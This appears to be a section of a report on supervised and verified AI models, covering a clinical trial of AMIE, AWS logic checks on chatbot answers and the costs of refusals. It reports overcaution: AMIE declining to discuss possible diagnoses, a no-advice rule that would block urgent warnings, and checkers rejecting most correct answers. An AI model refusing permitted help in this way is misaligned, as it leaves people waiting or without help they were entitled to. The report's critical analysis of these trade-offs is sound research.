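In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested a later version with 100 patients before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, and presented them as topics to discuss with their clinician. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it.

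The supervising physicians did not stop any of the 100 conversations, so we can be 95% confident that the true rate of stops for similar patients is below about 3%. They added comments in three cases, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, so it gives no evidence about people in Tessa's audience.

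AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 88 of 98 cases (90%), and its first suggestion was right in 55 (56%). The final diagnosis came from the patient's records eight weeks later. In 52 cases no test had confirmed it, and the clinician who made it may have read AMIE's list, which could have raised the score. However, accuracy was also high in the cases where a test had confirmed the diagnosis.

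Independent physicians rated the clinicians' and AMIE's diagnoses as similar, but found the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of an appointment with the patient, and most of those who answered the survey had also seen AMIE's summary. Live supervision used more physician time than it saved, so the trial supports the claim that AMIE is safe when closely supervised, but not that it can work independently.

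### Checking a leave entitlement with logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells Automated Reasoning checks to companies for verifying a chatbot's answers about company policy. Its engineers explain the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues), an updated version of a 2025 paper by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues.

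First, an LLM turns the policy document into variables and logical rules, which the company's experts can correct. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* uses the example of a policy that gives parental leave to employees with at least one year of service. As a rule, this becomes

months of service ≥ 12 → entitled to leave.

When the chatbot answers a question, three LLMs separately translate the answer into a premise and a conclusion. "You have worked here for 18 months, so you qualify" becomes the premise "months of service = 18" and the conclusion "entitled to leave". If the three translations agree, a solver looks for a case in which the rule and the premise are true but the conclusion is false. In this example it finds none, so the answer is valid.

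| Chatbot's answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| You have worked here for 18 months, so you qualify | Valid | It follows from the rule |
| You have worked here for 18 months, so you do not qualify | Invalid | It contradicts the rule |
| You have worked here for eight months, so you do not qualify | Satisfiable | The rule allows it but does not require it |

The last verdict may be surprising, but the rule doesn't specify whether employees with less than a year of service qualify for leave. Most people would assume they don't. An expert could add that to the rule after checking that no other page of the handbook gives newer employees leave. Somebody has to decide what the policy means before the solver can compute the right answer.

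Suppose an employee spent ten months as a contractor before joining the staff five months ago. One LLM might translate this as 15 months of service and another as five, and the checker would then report an ambiguous translation. But if all three LLMs chose 15 and the company counts only time on the staff, the solver would reason correctly from a false premise and approve a false answer.

The policy's variables also don't cover every question. The AWS user guide *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. The checker might mark this as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. The checker ignores text unrelated to the policy and only reports its findings, so the company's own software has to send, revise or block the answer.

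### What the 99% figure measures

AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and repeated the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). An and colleagues' own test shows that such a figure can leave out a lot.

The test used 563 answers to questions about policy documents and checked each one three times, for 1,689 decisions in total. The faulty answers contradicted the policy, left out a necessary condition, or answered a question that the document could not settle. No one had corrected the translated policies. The table compares the full method with a single translation and with three LLMs that judged the answers without logic.

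| Checker | Correct answers approved | Faulty answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, three translations must agree | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) | 10 of 558 (1.8%) |
| Logic, one translation | 317 of 1,131 (28.0%) | 27 of 558 (4.8%) |
| Three LLM judges must agree | 366 of 1,131 (32.4%) | 30 of 558 (5.4%) |

An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness" for the full method, calculated as 1 − 10/1,689. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%. They acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and they also report the share of correct answers that were approved. The full method's accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all verdicts that were right, was only 42%.

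The low false acceptance rate is still valuable. If 10% of a chatbot's answers were faulty, about 1.3% of the approved answers would be faulty, according to the formula for checkers in the section on hybrid tutors. But the checker would approve fewer than 14% of all answers.

Human review of the rules improved the checker's results in a case study of Ryanair's refund policy. After experts spent several hours correcting the translated rules, the checker approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 faulty ones, down from two. However, the experts had used some of the tests while making corrections, and zero out of 18 is still compatible with a false acceptance rate of about 15%.

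A chatbot can also revise a rejected answer, for example by adding a condition it had left out. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers the checker approved rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision. The same checker checked the revised answers, so this is a better measure of coverage than of accuracy.

### Translation is the weak step

There seem to be no independent public tests of Amazon's checker. The closest outside evidence is Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett's *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, a Stanford study of how well LLMs translate laws into logic. It used 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas.

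An LLM translated each rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and a solver compared the two logical versions. They matched for 45% to 66% of the rules, depending on the model and the type of law. A mismatch could come from an error in either of the later translations, so it doesn't prove that the first one was wrong. When an LLM diagnosed and repaired the mismatches, the best combination of models produced matching versions for 95% of the wildlife rules.

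The two logical versions can also match when the translation is wrong. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version will lack it too, and the two logical versions will still agree. A separate language model flagged apparent changes in meaning in about 16% of the matching rules, although that model also makes mistakes.

The rules that were hard to repair often had exceptions, several combined conditions, or thresholds that depended on something else. Company policies contain many such rules. Ryanair's policy rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions later. The automatic translation did not connect the exceptions to the rule, so the checker rejected a correct answer about a passenger whom the airline had not allowed to board.

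AWS acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the results depend on how well a customer defines the policy. In *Automated Reasoning policy best practices*, it advises customers to begin with one well-defined section, such as parental leave eligibility. Starting with one section reduces translation errors but leaves more questions outside the specification.

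### What a refusal costs

An and colleagues argue that in safety-critical work a false approval does far more harm than a false rejection, because the chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass it to a person. This is reasonable if a person is available. But the company bears most of the cost of a refund promised by mistake, while the customer has to wait when an answer is rejected. A company that sets the threshold by its own losses alone will reject answers too often.

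A simple calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Let e be the chance that an answer is wrong, H the harm a wrong answer does, and R the harm of giving no answer. If a correct answer does no harm, answering is better when

eH < R, or e < R/H.

If a wrong answer is 50 times as harmful as no answer, the assistant should answer only when its chance of error is below 2%. If users can no longer get help elsewhere and having no answer becomes ten times as harmful as before, the limit rises to 20%.

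NEDA's decision to close its helpline changed R because Tessa, a prevention programme, was designed to send women with a likely eating disorder to other help, including the helpline. Without the helpline, a reply such as "I don't have an answer to that yet" might end the conversation. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that fewer than 20% of people who develop an eating disorder receive treatment, and warn that a bad experience with a chatbot could delay or prevent someone from seeking help.

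This is a reason to judge a script by what happens to the people it cannot help. It doesn't justify the generated dieting advice, since nobody had shown that the advice had a low enough error rate. Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, describe a scripted chatbot for people waiting for eating disorder treatment. They built it because early treatment is critical and short sessions with a person are not always available. A limited assistant can be much better than nothing for those people, as long as it doesn't replace the treatment.

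AMIE's rule has a similar drawback. When a patient actor asked whether the symptoms could be something serious like cancer, AMIE said it could not give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities. A physician would answer later, which may be acceptable after an hour but cruel after a week. The study did not measure how long patients would wait.

Emergencies are a harder case for the rule against individual advice. The study defines such advice to include recommending a referral or other intervention, so telling a patient with chest pain to go to hospital would seem to break the rule. The reviewing physicians commonly added more urgent care to the notes, and some complained that the system gave them too few ways to escalate a case or contact the patient. A rule against advice needs an explicit exception for urgent warnings, even if that exception sometimes causes a false alarm.

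When a limited assistant refuses a question, some users may also turn to a general chatbot that no clinician supervises. In the Boston trial, 24% of the patients had already used a chatbot for their own health. The limited assistant's error rate would look excellent because it would not include the answers those users got elsewhere.

How much harm a refusal does depends heavily on what happens next. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, an LLM assistant for community health workers in India, who often have only a few weeks of training. When ASHABot cannot answer a question, it passes the question to nurse-midwives, who agree on a reply. Their reply then becomes part of the system's knowledge, so the next health worker with the same question may not have to wait.
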